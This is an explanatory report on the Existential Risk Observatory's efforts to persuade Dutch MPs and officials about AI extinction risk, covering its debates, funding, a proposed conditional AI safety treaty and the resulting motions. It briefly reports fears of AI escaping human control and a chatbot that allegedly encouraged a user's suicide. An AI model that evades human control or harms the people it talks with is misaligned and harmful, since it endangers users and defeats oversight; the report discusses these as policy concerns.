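# Ruben Dieleman and the Existential Risk Observatory's lobbying of the Dutch parliament on AI

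## Who are Ruben Dieleman and the Existential Risk Observatory, and what did they ask of politicians?

The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) is a small nonprofit in Amsterdam that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Otto Barten founded it in May 2021 and directs it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. ERO's main concern is artificial intelligence (AI) that grows too capable for people to control. It writes for newspapers and magazines, holds public events and does research. It has also sought out ministry officials and members of the Tweede Kamer, the 150-seat Dutch House of Representatives.

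The terms "AI safety" and "AI alignment" recur in those contacts. AI safety covers research and policy that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. AI alignment is the narrower task of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, though Dutch parliamentary papers use the word more broadly to mean AI that conforms to society's norms.

The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) has published accounts of its political work, but they leave Ruben Dieleman's role unclear. He is not among the seven team members ERO introduced in August 2021. ERO's *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk*, written after a 2023 debate in Amsterdam, mentions a volunteer lobbyist and a freelance public-relations adviser but names neither, so Dieleman cannot be identified as either one. When ERO held drinks for policymakers in The Hague after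 the first AI Safety Summit, it announced Barten as its own speaker. None of these accounts gives Dieleman's title, the dates of his involvement or his views on AI. ERO's public positions appeared under Barten's name or the organisation's, so they cannot be credited to Dieleman personally.

### Why start with public awareness?

Barten trained as a physicist and sustainable energy engineer. According to the OECD's short biography, *Otto Barten*, Barten changed careers after concluding that existential risks were even more important than climate change. ERO's founding argument was that most people had never heard of such risks, and that the researchers who studied them understandably put research ahead of explaining it. ERO expected greater awareness to bring more talent, funding and institutes to the field, and to lead society to give the risks higher priority and respond more robustly. As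 it turned towards parliament, ERO added support for regulation to these expected benefits.

ERO began in the Netherlands because its personal network was there. It aimed to increase the number of articles on existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by at least 25% by the end of March 2022, and it reported that it had succeeded (Existential Risk Observatory, 2022). In 2021 the national print media ran seven articles on existential risk and AI without ERO's help, and ERO added two, in *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*. This was a 29% increase, though ERO would have missed its target with one article fewer.

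ERO began surveying readers to find out whether its articles changed their minds. In a November 2024 fundraising appeal, Barten reported that between 34% and 50% of readers newly connected AI with human extinction after reading an ERO article, and that about half of the effect lasted. Each of those figures comes from about 50 respondents. At that sample size, a measured 40% is compatible with a true value between roughly 26% and 54%, so the surveys support the claim that the articles persuade some readers but provide little evidence about which articles are most persuasive.

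There is less evidence that public awareness leads to laws. Barten estimated that about 15% of the American public was aware of AI as an existential risk, and he blamed low awareness for the failure of rules such as SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing of large AI models. He argued that people won't solve a problem they don't see. But California's legislators passed SB 1047 despite low awareness, before it was vetoed. This suggests that a few informed politicians can get a bill a long way toward becoming law. ERO's Dutch events fit that explanation better than they fit its founding theory, since they targeted policymakers and what ERO calls leading voices of the societal debate.

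### Who paid for it?

ERO was self-funded at first. *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* (van Heezik, 2023), an article in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, reported that by late 2023 Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was sponsoring ERO and Barten was working there full-time. The article is not entirely reliable on ERO's beginnings. It describes Barten as a student and in one passage calls Tallinn a co-founder, whereas ERO's own introduction describes Barten as an engineer who had already sold a company and names only him as founder. The sponsorship is consistent with Barten's later list of funders, which includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that Tallinn largely finances. The other funders he listed were the Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank.

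Barten called the sums relatively modest and wrote in November 2024 that ERO had about five months of money left. He put the cost of an event at around $20,000 and that of a policy paper at around $18,000.

Van Heezik worries more about whose interests such money serves. Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at TU Delft, told him that talk of superintelligence helps technology companies draw attention away from present harms and so avoid regulation. Tallinn also owns part of Anthropic, an AI company that competes on safety, and van Heezik reasons that Tallinn could therefore profit from public concern about safety. ERO had tried to answer a related worry in 2021, when it looked at social-media responses to earlier articles on existential risk and saw no significant sign of panic or of other topics losing attention. Such responses are a poor test of whether other topics lose attention, because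 they cannot show what editors and politicians would otherwise have spent their time on. The charge of serving the industry has some force against a lobby that asks only for research, but much less against ERO's eventual demand for a halt to training, which would hurt Anthropic along with its competitors.

### From more research to a conditional treaty

In Dutch opinion pieces, ERO at first urged the government to take modest, cheap steps, such as funding more AI safety research. Barten moved to stronger proposals more quickly in his international writing. TIME's list of his articles, *Otto Barten*, begins with a February 2023 warning that uncontrollable AI looked more likely than ever, followed by two pieces supporting a pause and, on 15 November 2024, a proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

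The treaty was meant to get around political resistance to pausing AI development. The activist group PauseAI had proposed an international agreement to do this worldwide, but Barten wrote in TIME that many people found the idea hard to accept while human-level AI might still be a long way off. He also thought that one more breakthrough could bring such AI within a few months of training, leaving no time to negotiate. He therefore proposed that states agree in advance on what they would do, and act only once a stated condition held. He modeled this on the "if-then commitments" that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in *Science* earlier that year.

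In the *TIME* version, the signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. Public AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide what counted as too close. The restriction would not cover the AI of 2024 or later systems built for a single task, such as finding medicines. Laboratories could also keep building general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a certain level. Barten gave 0.002% a year as an example.

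Four months later, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) turned the idea into a list of provisions in a 34-page preprint, *International Agreements on AI Safety*. It first proposes that states regulate only models whose training takes more than a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. More computation tends to produce more capable models, and regulators can detect and count it. The preprint leaves the safety institutes to set the threshold. Other treaty proposals that it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with "systemic risk". The threshold would determine whether the treaty affected a few companies or much of the industry.

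A safety institute or another public body would examine each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's information security and risk management. The rules would cover both civilian and military models. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt a joint international laboratory, whereas several rival proposals reserve the most advanced work for one.

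The trigger is broader than in *TIME* because it covers malicious use and other malfunctions as well as loss of control. It is also ambiguous. One sentence requires that the institutes "be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", while the next has states pause development if the institutes determine that a model does pose one. If an institute cannot tell, which may be the usual case, the developer has to stop under the first wording but may continue under the second. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the post that announced the preprint, follows the second.

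The risk is hard to judge, as the preprint acknowledges. Evaluators do not yet know how to build valid, reliable and comprehensive tests, and small changes to a prompt can alter the result. The British institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The percentage in *TIME* therefore looks more exact than it is. Barten presented 0.002% a year as the threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors. The preprint cites a goal of the American nuclear regulator that is five times looser, a frequency of reactor core damage below 0.01% a year, though the figures may partly differ because they count different accidents. Engineers can estimate such frequencies from known components and decades of operation, but they have neither for loss of control over AI. Barten has since taken up this problem in a project, run with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute,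 that seeks agreement among researchers on how exactly AI could threaten humanity.

Several parties would check compliance. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers are and report how much computation they use. Governments would track the trade in AI chips through customs and financial data, use remote sensing and energy data to look for undeclared data centres, and inspect sites, sometimes at another state's demand. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method and devices built into the chips as the least. They suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but each state would have to enforce a pause on its own territory. The provisions contain no penalty for a state that refuses. In the preprint, they favour offering trade and a share in the benefits of AI to encourage states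 to join.

China is another weak point. According to the *TIME* article, China already had a safety institute to which the treaty could delegate the decision, but the preprint reports that it had no official one, only five institutions that together did similar work.

### How an outsider reaches the Tweede Kamer

The Tweede Kamer can press the Dutch cabinet to argue abroad for a treaty that includes the United States and China, though it cannot bring those countries into one. It can also press the cabinet to adopt the parts of such a treaty that a single country can carry out alone. Scholefield and colleagues point to two: reporting duties for cloud companies within a country's borders, and a procedure for reporting harm caused by AI.

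An outsider usually starts with a member of parliament or the member's assistant, who is more often reachable. In the experience of the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO), people are invited more easily if they have published in mainstream media, have a good network and bring good policy proposals. For a member, AI risk is "just one of fifty issues", so ERO expected at most that members would make time for experts and use what they heard when drafting questions and motions.

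Specialist members meet in committees. AI falls mainly to the standing committee for Digital Affairs, which questions ministers in committee debates. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) records one such debate, held on 25 January 2023 with the minister of Economic Affairs and the state secretary for digitalisation. It covered the cabinet's response to a report on AI by the government's scientific advisory council. Committees also hold round tables, where invited experts and interest groups answer members' questions. Round tables are useful to lobbyists because they are public and reach members from several parties at once.

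Some of the steps a member can take afterwards carry more weight than others. A motion is a short text in which the chamber asks the government to do something, which suits a lobby with a single, modest request. *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (Dekker-Abdulaziz, 2023), on AI alignment, has the usual structure: a few considerations, a conclusion drawn from them, and a request. Members table motions in plenary session, often in a brief follow-up to a committee debate. A motion that passes does not bind the government in law, but a minister who ignores it has to explain that to a majority.

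Any member can send written questions without a majority, and the minister has to reply in writing, in principle within three weeks, though it can take much longer. The answers in *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026), about an autonomous AI assistant, arrived after 82 days. Those in *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski* (Rajkowski and Beljaarts, 2024), about a letter in which employees called OpenAI reckless, took 91 days. Both sets of questions begin by asking whether the minister knows of a particular news report. ERO's press work could therefore help its lobbying, because a newspaper article gives a member an occasion to ask a question. The member gets information and a written position to use against the cabinet later.

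An *initiatiefnota* takes far more work than a motion. It is a policy paper in which a member analyses a problem and asks the chamber to endorse a list of proposals to the government. The cabinet normally responds in writing and the member defends the paper in a committee debate, so a subject that would get two minutes as a motion can get an afternoon. The paper can set out a plan with several connected parts, such as compute reporting, audits and a diplomatic effort. The cabinet can still decline to carry out what the chamber endorses, because the paper is not a bill.

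## How did ERO make its case to members of parliament and officials?

Before its first public debate, ERO contacted members of the Tweede Kamer and their assistants and met privately with several of them. In its account of this period, ERO does not name the members it met or report what they said. It had help from a lobbyist and a public-relations adviser, and it recommends that others who can afford such help get it too.

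The public debate gave ERO's case an authority that its own staff could not supply. ERO would put members of parliament on stage with recognised experts on existential risk and expected the experts to influence them. Members could get media attention and learn about the subject. ERO also wanted to reach journalists, opinion makers, scientists and artists. It hoped to widen the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as respectable, so that a politician could raise human extinction without looking foolish.

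### The first evening at Pakhuis de Zwijger

The debate took place at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debate centre in Amsterdam, probably in the spring of 2023. The venue's announcement, *Existential risks of artificial intelligence*, describes ChatGPT and Bing Chat as new. ERO writes that the Tweede Kamer had already passed a motion on AI safety research. Members tabled motions on AI in plenary session on 28 March, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023). If the research motion was one of them, the debate took place in the last days of March at the earliest.

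Tickets were free, and ERO filled all 320 seats of what it calls the largest debate hall in Amsterdam. It advertised through its own social media, the venue, a Dutch technology newsletter and WhatsApp groups of the effective altruism movement, which counts AI among its main concerns. Some of the audience therefore probably already agreed with ERO.

After an introductory talk and some documentary clips, Stuart Russell spoke by video link and took questions. Russell is a professor at Berkeley who co-wrote the leading undergraduate textbook on AI and later wrote *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under control. A panel of five followed:

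- Queeny Rajkowski, member for the VVD, the centre-right party that was then the largest in government. She covered digitalisation, cybersecurity and the intelligence service AIVD.
- Lammert van Raan, member for the Party for the Animals, a left-wing party that focuses on animal rights and climate. He covered IT and privacy as well as climate and energy.
- Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk. He had worked on the European Union's AI Act.
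- Nandi Robijns, an AI and data consultant at the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations.
- Tim Bakker, a doctoral student in AI at the University of Amsterdam.

ERO chose participants who suited its purpose. Both politicians already dealt with digital policy and came from opposite sides of the chamber, and the moderator knew the subject. ERO wrote the panel questions and sent them to the panellists beforehand, though the audience could also ask its own.

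The evening cost less than €2,000, or about €6 a seat, with most of the money going to the venue. That figure excludes the labour of two senior team members, who spent roughly four weeks of full-time work on the event over about three months. Barten's later estimate of $20,000 for an event includes organisers' hours as well as travel and hotels, so much of the apparent tenfold rise may come from including more types of costs.

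### What ERO thought it had achieved

In ERO's view, the debate opened the Overton window for most attendees. ERO surveyed readers of its articles, but it judged the debate by impressions and people's remarks. One journalist said that AI existential risk "is now suddenly a thing", and another interviewed Russell afterwards for a newspaper. Someone in a WhatsApp group found it "surreal to see politicians take AIS [AI safety] seriously". These remarks come from people who chose to attend or already followed the subject, so they are weak evidence of opinion in The Hague.

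According to the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO), both members of parliament proposed a follow-up meeting with ERO and the other panellists, and one suggested "what politics should do" as the topic. ERO judged them quite open to discussing policy, at least directly after the debate, but doubted that they yet understood the risk thoroughly or would introduce policies themselves.

It is unclear whether the follow-up meeting took place. When Barten summarised ERO's record for potential funders in November 2024, he listed four debates with experts, journalists and members of parliament, and mentioned policy advice in general terms, but did not mention the meeting. This is a slight reason to think that nothing came of the proposal, since a working session with members of two Dutch parties would have been worth telling funders about. However, the appeal was short and written for international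 readers.

### A second evening in Amsterdam

The main guest at ERO's second evening at Pakhuis de Zwijger was Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, a London company that does technical research on AI safety. He also spoke remotely. The panelists were Brakel; Joep Meindertsma, a PauseAI founder who had given up running an IT company to become an activist; and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of parliament for the social-liberal party D66 who sat on the digital affairs committee. The evening must have taken place after May 2023, when PauseAI demonstrated in London, because the Pakhuis de Zwijger announcement refers to PauseAI protests in Brussels and London.

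Dekker-Abdulaziz needed less persuading than the members at the first debate, since she had recently tabled the motion on AI safety research, which the chamber adopted unanimously. She was useful to ERO because she could tell an audience what the Tweede Kamer might do next, and because her presence showed other politicians that the subject was safe to take up. The announcement also promised experts in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, but none of the four listed speakers fits that description.

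### Officials, round tables and summits

ERO's contacts with ministries are less well documented. Robijns sat on the first panel, but she was a consultant and did not represent the minister. ERO targeted officials more directly after the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited policymakers, academics and other experts to drinks in The Hague, where Barten was to discuss what role the Netherlands could play. Risto Uuk, who led EU research at the Future of Life Institute, was to speak about the AI Act, which negotiators had not yet finished. Thirty-two people attended, but the guest list is not public, so it is unclear how many worked for a ministry.

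ERO's accounts of its work do not mention a parliamentary round table. Other organisations seek members' attention by submitting papers to these meetings. For a round table in March 2026 on making the best use of AI's opportunities, KickstartAI (2026) wrote that trust in the technology had grown but that organisations often failed to take the next step. Ahold Delhaize, ING, KLM and the railway company NS set up KickstartAI to speed up the use of AI. ERO had no comparable backing from Dutch employers, and its message was poorly suited to a meeting about opportunities.

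By then ERO had begun holding debates abroad. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, it held one with Conjecture just outside Bletchley Park. In *Announcing #AISummitTalks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, ERO complained that only 150 people could attend the summit and offered 300 places at its own event. Russell, Leahy and Brakel returned. The panel also included Jaan Tallinn, who sponsored ERO, and the head of the International Center for Future Generations, which Barten later named as a funder. None of the named speakers was a Dutch politician.

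An online debate followed in May 2024, around the time of the second summit, in Seoul. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave the keynote, and the panel included a journalist from the Dutch newspaper *NRC* but again no politician. Wood (2024) published all 88 audience questions in *A potential goldmine of unanswered questions*. Two were about whether it was more important to inform the public or high-level decision-makers, a choice ERO itself faced. For the next summit, in Paris, ERO organised another debate with Bengio. In *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio*, ERO argued that the summit's programme left the problem of losing control of AI relatively untouched.

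None of the programmes or accounts of these events mentions Dieleman. Wood, who moderated in May 2024, thanked Barten as lead organiser and Jesper Heshusius and Joep Sauren for their support. Dieleman may still have taken part in private meetings, since ERO did not publish who attended them.

### Why was there no sceptic on the stage?

After the first evening, several people told ERO that they would have preferred more of a debate, because the panellists mostly agreed. ERO had arranged it that way because it thought a sceptic might make it harder to win over the politicians, and that people could already hear the opposing view in many other debates and articles. Looking back, ERO considered this mostly right. It thought that including prominent sceptics in a debate less focused on policy might attract more interest, but might also carry more risk.

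The other side does get a hearing elsewhere, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, also find such criticism particularly in popular media. But a member who takes up the subject will hear the objections again from colleagues and ministers, and will have to answer them without Russell. Including the objections in the evening would have prepared Rajkowski and van Raan better for that. It would also have told ERO more about what they believed, since politicians reveal very little by agreeing with a famous professor in front of a full hall when they have received the questions beforehand.

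In its account, ERO treats scepticism as a single position, but critics held at least two. Some think AI cannot cause human extinction, while others leave that question open and object to the warning's effect on policy. Members of parliament have more reason to listen to the second group, because they decide which dangers get committee time.

### Does extinction risk distract from present harms?

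The best-known Dutch critic of this second kind is Roel Dobbe, a TU Delft computer scientist who says that talk of superintelligence helps technology companies escape regulation. He told van Heezik that no scientific evidence supports the case for existential risk, and that the field defines danger too narrowly, as extinction caused by a superintelligence. He also rejects AI alignment as the remedy because, in his view, nobody can build safety into an AI system, any more than into an atomic bomb or even a hammer. He argues that safety depends on how people use a thing and in what setting, as engineers who study the safety of whole systems have long known.

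Computable (2023), an IT trade publication, discussed Dobbe's argument alongside the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly with the help of an algorithm. It noted that overly complex software has long caused safety problems in aviation and space travel, and that Dutch public bodies have the same trouble with systems much simpler than ChatGPT. Dobbe warns that calling AI a superintelligence shifts responsibility from people to the technology.

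Some of his comparisons do not support his argument. A hammer does nothing until someone picks it up, whereas ERO worries about systems that pursue goals without a user's direction. Governments have dealt with the atomic bomb largely by restricting who may build one, which is close to what ERO's treaty would do with the most capable AI. His argument is stronger against alignment research, the remedy ERO and the Tweede Kamer took up first, because if safety depends on the setting, a laboratory cannot ensure it alone, however well funded.

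In *'Safety Washing' bij de AI Safety Summit in het Verenigd Koninkrijk*, Dobbe calls for a more inclusive and democratic process for deciding which risks are acceptable. By "safety washing" he means making a show of concern about safety while leaving business free to carry on. An opinion piece about the same summit from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that proven safety methods would reveal unacceptable risks in both large and small models. ERO's treaty would not cover small models, because it would apply only above a certain amount of computation.

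The quarrel affected a petition that Meindertsma and others launched in June 2023, calling on politicians to take control of AI. His first draft gave existential risk more prominence. He told van Heezik that fewer people would have signed that version, so the organisers shifted the emphasis to prejudice, disinformation and threats to privacy. Well-known writers such as Bas Heijne and Sander Schimmelpenninck signed, but the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and Waag Futurelab, an Amsterdam institute for technology and society, refused. Van Heezik attributes this to an aversion to the subject of existential risk among such organisations, but he quotes neither of them on their reasons.

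Waag's *Regulating AI we can prevent harm* helps explain the refusal. It describes superintelligence as a sales promise from Sam Altman of OpenAI and other technology bosses, who, it says, expect society to accept environmental damage and the dismantling of democracy in return. But like the petition, it calls for politicians to take AI legislation seriously.

Meindertsma sees no conflict between the two concerns, replying that people who worry about extinction also pay attention to other dangers. The lack of scientific proof did not trouble him much given the stakes, and he thought a conceivable disaster was enough to justify research and precaution. He prefers to speak of catastrophic risks, and the one that worried him most was criminals using AI to break into computer systems. He said this would only take an AI better than a good hacker at finding security flaws, not a superintelligence.

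The petition supports him on one point. The Dutch campaigners who feared extinction gave space to AI's current harms in order to win allies, the opposite of what one would expect from the distraction argument. But even a brief mention of existential risk apparently kept two experienced organisations away from a campaign for regulation that they might otherwise have joined. In a small country with few such groups, their absence is a real loss, whether or not the warning is true.

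Some institutions take a middle position. *In de greep van AI* (2024), from the Hague security think tank HCSS, accepts that long-term worries about superintelligence are not entirely unfounded, but concludes that for now they mainly draw attention away from many smaller risks that add up. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp write for the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch that they also take long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions on superintelligence get in the way of effective rules.

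The sharper version was still circulating in November 2026. In the Belgian analysis *Doemdenkbeelden domineren niet zomaar AI-debat*, Walraven (2026) describes a sequence in which an insider predicts the apocalypse, chief executives plead for a slowdown, and the same executives then visit the White House to make vague agreements on self-regulation. He adds that AI scientists see no need to fear a superintelligence that escapes human control, which is wrong as a generalization because Russell and Bengio do fear it. His complaint about self-regulation is better founded, but it does not set him apart from ERO, which wants public institutes to make the decision. Paul Verhagen, an analyst at HCSS, came close to the same demand when he said in NPO Radio 1's *'Onevenredig' veel aandacht voor doemscenario's AI?* that the fundamental problem was a lack of democratic control over technology.

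Present harms were on the agenda when ERO arrived, at least in the Tweede Kamer. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the plenary debate of 28 March 2023, a member pointed out that the AI Act might take some time and asked the cabinet to take stock of AI's negative effects in the meantime.

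## Which motions and questions came from the members ERO met, and did ERO cause them?

On 28 March 2023, Queeny Rajkowski, who later sat on ERO's first panel, tabled a motion asking the cabinet to take stock of AI's negative effects. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a guest at ERO's second evening, tabled two motions on AI the same day. Her motion on AI safety research comes closest to what ERO wanted, because funding for such research was among the first things ERO asked of the government. Her other motion and Rajkowski's deal mainly with AI that people were already using.

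### The motion on AI safety research

Dekker-Abdulaziz notes that AI applications are developing ever faster and bring opportunities as well as challenges. She also cites a warning from the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which had published a 500-page report on AI in 2021, that these applications should conform to society's norms and values. Next to the warning she puts the English term "AI alignment" in brackets. She concludes that AI applications develop best when they follow this principle, and that this requires new research, "also called AI safety research". She therefore wants the government to consider how to encourage such research, for example at an organisation like NWO, the Dutch research council.

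Both English terms come from ERO's field, but the motion uses them in the broad parliamentary sense, which also covers much simpler software. In the same debate, Socialist Party member Leijten described an algorithm that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. It gave high risk scores to single women on benefits with a second nationality. Such an algorithm is misaligned in the motion's sense, though nobody has lost control of it. The motion does not mention extinction or loss of control.

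The request is also weak, because the government only has to "consider how" it can encourage research, and the motion sets no budget, deadline or duty to report back.

Nobody discussed these points in the chamber. The debate was about the government's use of algorithms, and Dekker-Abdulaziz had requested it because of worries about TikTok. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023), she had seventeen seconds left when she reached the motion, and she read it out without explanation. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, answered in two sentences. She described the motion as a proposal to research AI safety and left the decision to the chamber, which in practice means the government has no objection.

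The chamber adopted the motion unanimously on 4 April (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, 2023). The other votes from that debate suggest that this was due more to the government's consent than to concern about AI safety. Of the ten motions put to a vote, all four that Van Huffelen had left to the chamber passed, three of them unanimously. Only one of the six she had advised against passed, after Leijten had softened it.

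The five motions that failed would have imposed firmer duties. One would have equipped the data protection authority to supervise how algorithms work, and another would have required public bodies to register all their high-risk algorithms that year. Rajkowski's party, the VVD, voted against all five, and Dekker-Abdulaziz's party, D66, voted against four.

### What the government did with it

Van Huffelen returned to the debate in a letter of 24 May 2023 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2023). She promised an update on a motion about expert teams that would inspect algorithms, but did not mention the motion on research. That motion is also missing from *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen*, a government list of the motions that its 2024 vision on generative AI settled or addressed.

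The government may still have acted on the request despite these omissions. The letter was mainly about supervision, the list covers only motions related to the vision, and the education ministry, which is responsible for NWO, may have handled the request separately. But neither document links the motion to any NWO programme or budget, so there is no evidence that it led to research that would not have happened anyway.

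Because its definition was broad, the motion was also easy to satisfy with existing policy. On 13 March, two weeks before Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled it, ministers answered written questions from her and her D66 colleague Van Meenen. In their answers (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Van Meenen and colleagues, 2023, *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Van Meenen*), the ministers put the AiNed investment programme at almost €230 million for AI knowledge, innovation and talent. They also mentioned 22 "ELSA labs", which study the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. If AI safety research means research into whether AI conforms to our norms and values, those labs were already doing it. ERO wanted research on keeping control of very capable systems, but a government could comply with the motion without funding any of that research.

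### The two motions on AI products

Rajkowski tabled her motion in a separate debate on AI straight afterwards. She quoted chatbots that had told users "I want to be human" and "please be my friend", and cited that morning's *De Telegraaf* report of a suicide in Belgium that a chatbot had allegedly encouraged. Besides the inventory of harms, she wanted the cabinet to ask organisations how they were reducing AI's risks before the AI Act applied, and to report by summer 2023.

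Her motion led to the only exchange that evening about whether AI might act on its own. Van Weerdenburg, a member for the radical-right PVV, asked whether users had simply told the chatbot to play a person trapped in a machine. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, she warned colleagues not to pretend that AI could already think autonomously, though she added that it might one day, "hopefully not". Rajkowski conceded that the prompts might explain the examples but thought they should make no difference. She said that a chatbot should refuse to write a discriminatory algorithm and that its output should always fit Dutch norms and values. Her concern was chatbots that follow users' instructions too readily, whereas ERO mainly fears AI that nobody can control.

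Dekker-Abdulaziz spoke of a race between the big technology companies, fraud in schools and chatbots that might replace office workers. She called the government's 2019 AI action plan long outdated. In her second motion, she therefore asked for a comprehensive view of the use, potential and risks of new AI products such as generative AI. Micky Adriaansens, the minister of Economic Affairs, called this a very good idea and left it to the chamber to decide on both motions.

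Before the vote on 4 April, the two members signed each other's motions, which gave both texts new numbers. *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023) kept the wording of Rajkowski's original. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023) shows that every group except Groep Van Haga, a small right-wing splinter group, supported both motions.

Groep Van Haga did support some action on AI. In a motion with the PVV, it had proposed that the government set up the national AI coordination centre that the WRR recommended. Adriaansens advised against the motion, all four governing parties voted no, and it failed.

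*Overzicht moties en toezeggingen* lists the two successful motions as wholly or partly settled by the vision on generative AI, though this came months after the deadline in Rajkowski's motion. It also lists a later motion in which the two members asked whether a Dutch advisory body could help the government respond to AI developments that could not wait for regulation.

### Rajkowski's questions about OpenAI

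On 10 June 2024 Rajkowski sent the government seven written questions about a warning from current and former OpenAI employees. She had read about it in a report by the public broadcaster NOS six days earlier. The employees' letter warned of deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and loss of control over autonomous AI systems, which they thought could lead to human extinction. Rajkowski asked about inequality and disinformation, and which other dangers the minister saw, but did not mention loss of control.

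Dirk Beljaarts, who had since become minister of Economic Affairs, answered on 9 September. He wrote that he recognised the risks named in the letter. Taken literally, that includes loss of control, but he discussed only disinformation, inequality and discrimination. Against disinformation, he cited the AI Act, which requires providers to mark synthetic images, sound and text so that software can detect them. On inequality, he referred to advice that the previous cabinet had requested from the Social and Economic Council, which includes representatives of employers and unions.

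Rajkowski also asked what the government could do before the AI Act fully applied, and whether it agreed that it should not wait. Beljaarts replied that authorities could act only against conduct that existing laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination, already prohibited. He added that two Dutch regulators had together received €3.1 million in 2024 to prepare for supervising the act.

Beljaarts's answer came closest to ERO's concern when he explained the rules for general AI models with "systemic risks". Developers must evaluate these models, assess and limit the risks, secure the models against hackers and report incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. But neither he nor Rajkowski discussed what should happen if an evaluation shows that a model is too dangerous, which is the situation ERO designed its treaty for.

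Another question was whether the Netherlands should try to get an "AI factory", a public computing facility for developing AI. Rajkowski had argued since January 2023 that the country should become a leader in AI, and she saw regulation and investment as parts of one policy. She also pressed for the advisory body. Beljaarts said the cabinet was still studying the body's form and powers and expected to report that autumn.

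### Could ERO have caused these acts?

The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) held its first public debate after the vote of 4 April, too late to cause any of the three motions. Its earlier private meetings remain a possible cause, but ERO has not published their dates and does not say in its account that Dekker-Abdulaziz attended one. Neither the three motions nor the debates of 28 March mention ERO or Ruben Dieleman.

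Two of the motions have well-documented origins outside ERO. In January 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Meenen put twelve questions to the government after press reports about pupils using ChatGPT for homework. They asked, among other things, whether the 2019 action plan was still adequate. The ministers answered that newer policy papers described the cabinet's current approach. Two weeks later, Dekker-Abdulaziz told the chamber that the plan was out of date and tabled her motion for a comprehensive view.

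Rajkowski's motion came out of a debate on AI that she had requested in 2022 (in September, she recalled, or perhaps as early as spring). She gave the chatbot incidents as her reason for tabling the motion. ERO may have encouraged either member, but both motions can be explained without ERO's influence.

The research motion is harder to explain, because nobody in the debate gave a reason for it and it combines ERO's early request with terms that few Dutch politicians used. Rajkowski had used such terms earlier, in the committee debate on the WRR report on 25 January 2023, when she proposed "value alignment AI" as a way to ensure that advanced AI always acts on values people consider important. She called it a difficult term and asked how one could build such values in.

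According to the Tweede Kamer's report, she also made this point on behalf of the Party for the Animals. That party had no member in the room, so someone, most likely Lammert van Raan, must have agreed it with her beforehand. Parties so far apart rarely share a speaking point on technology, and both politicians on ERO's first panel, held later, came from these two parties.

A briefing by ERO would explain this well, but ERO may instead have invited the two politicians because their parties had just raised alignment together. In the same speech, Rajkowski credited two mathematicians at TU Delft, Marieke Kootte and Vandana Dwarka, with another proposal, a profession of AI engineers trained in values and human rights, but she named no source for value alignment. This is slight evidence that the idea didn't come from ERO, though members may be more willing to credit academics than a lobby group.

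ERO's own account is stronger evidence against ERO having caused the research motion. In an article meant to persuade others that contact with politicians is worth the effort, ERO mentions the motion as something parliament had already done and takes no credit for it.

Van Raan's role is otherwise hard to trace. He spoke in neither debate on 28 March. His party, the Party for the Animals, voted for all thirteen motions from those debates that came to a vote, including the five that would have imposed firmer duties on algorithms. These votes fit a party that wanted stricter rules for algorithms generally, so they cannot be attributed to ERO's warnings.

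The evidence that other campaigners prompted the research motion is no stronger than the evidence that ERO did. PauseAI did not begin until later that spring. The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI reached the news around 29 March, a day after Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled the motion. The letter could have made the vote on 4 April easier, but the government had already dropped any objection by then. The institute's Mark Brakel might have briefed members privately, as ERO did, but there is no record that he did so on this subject.

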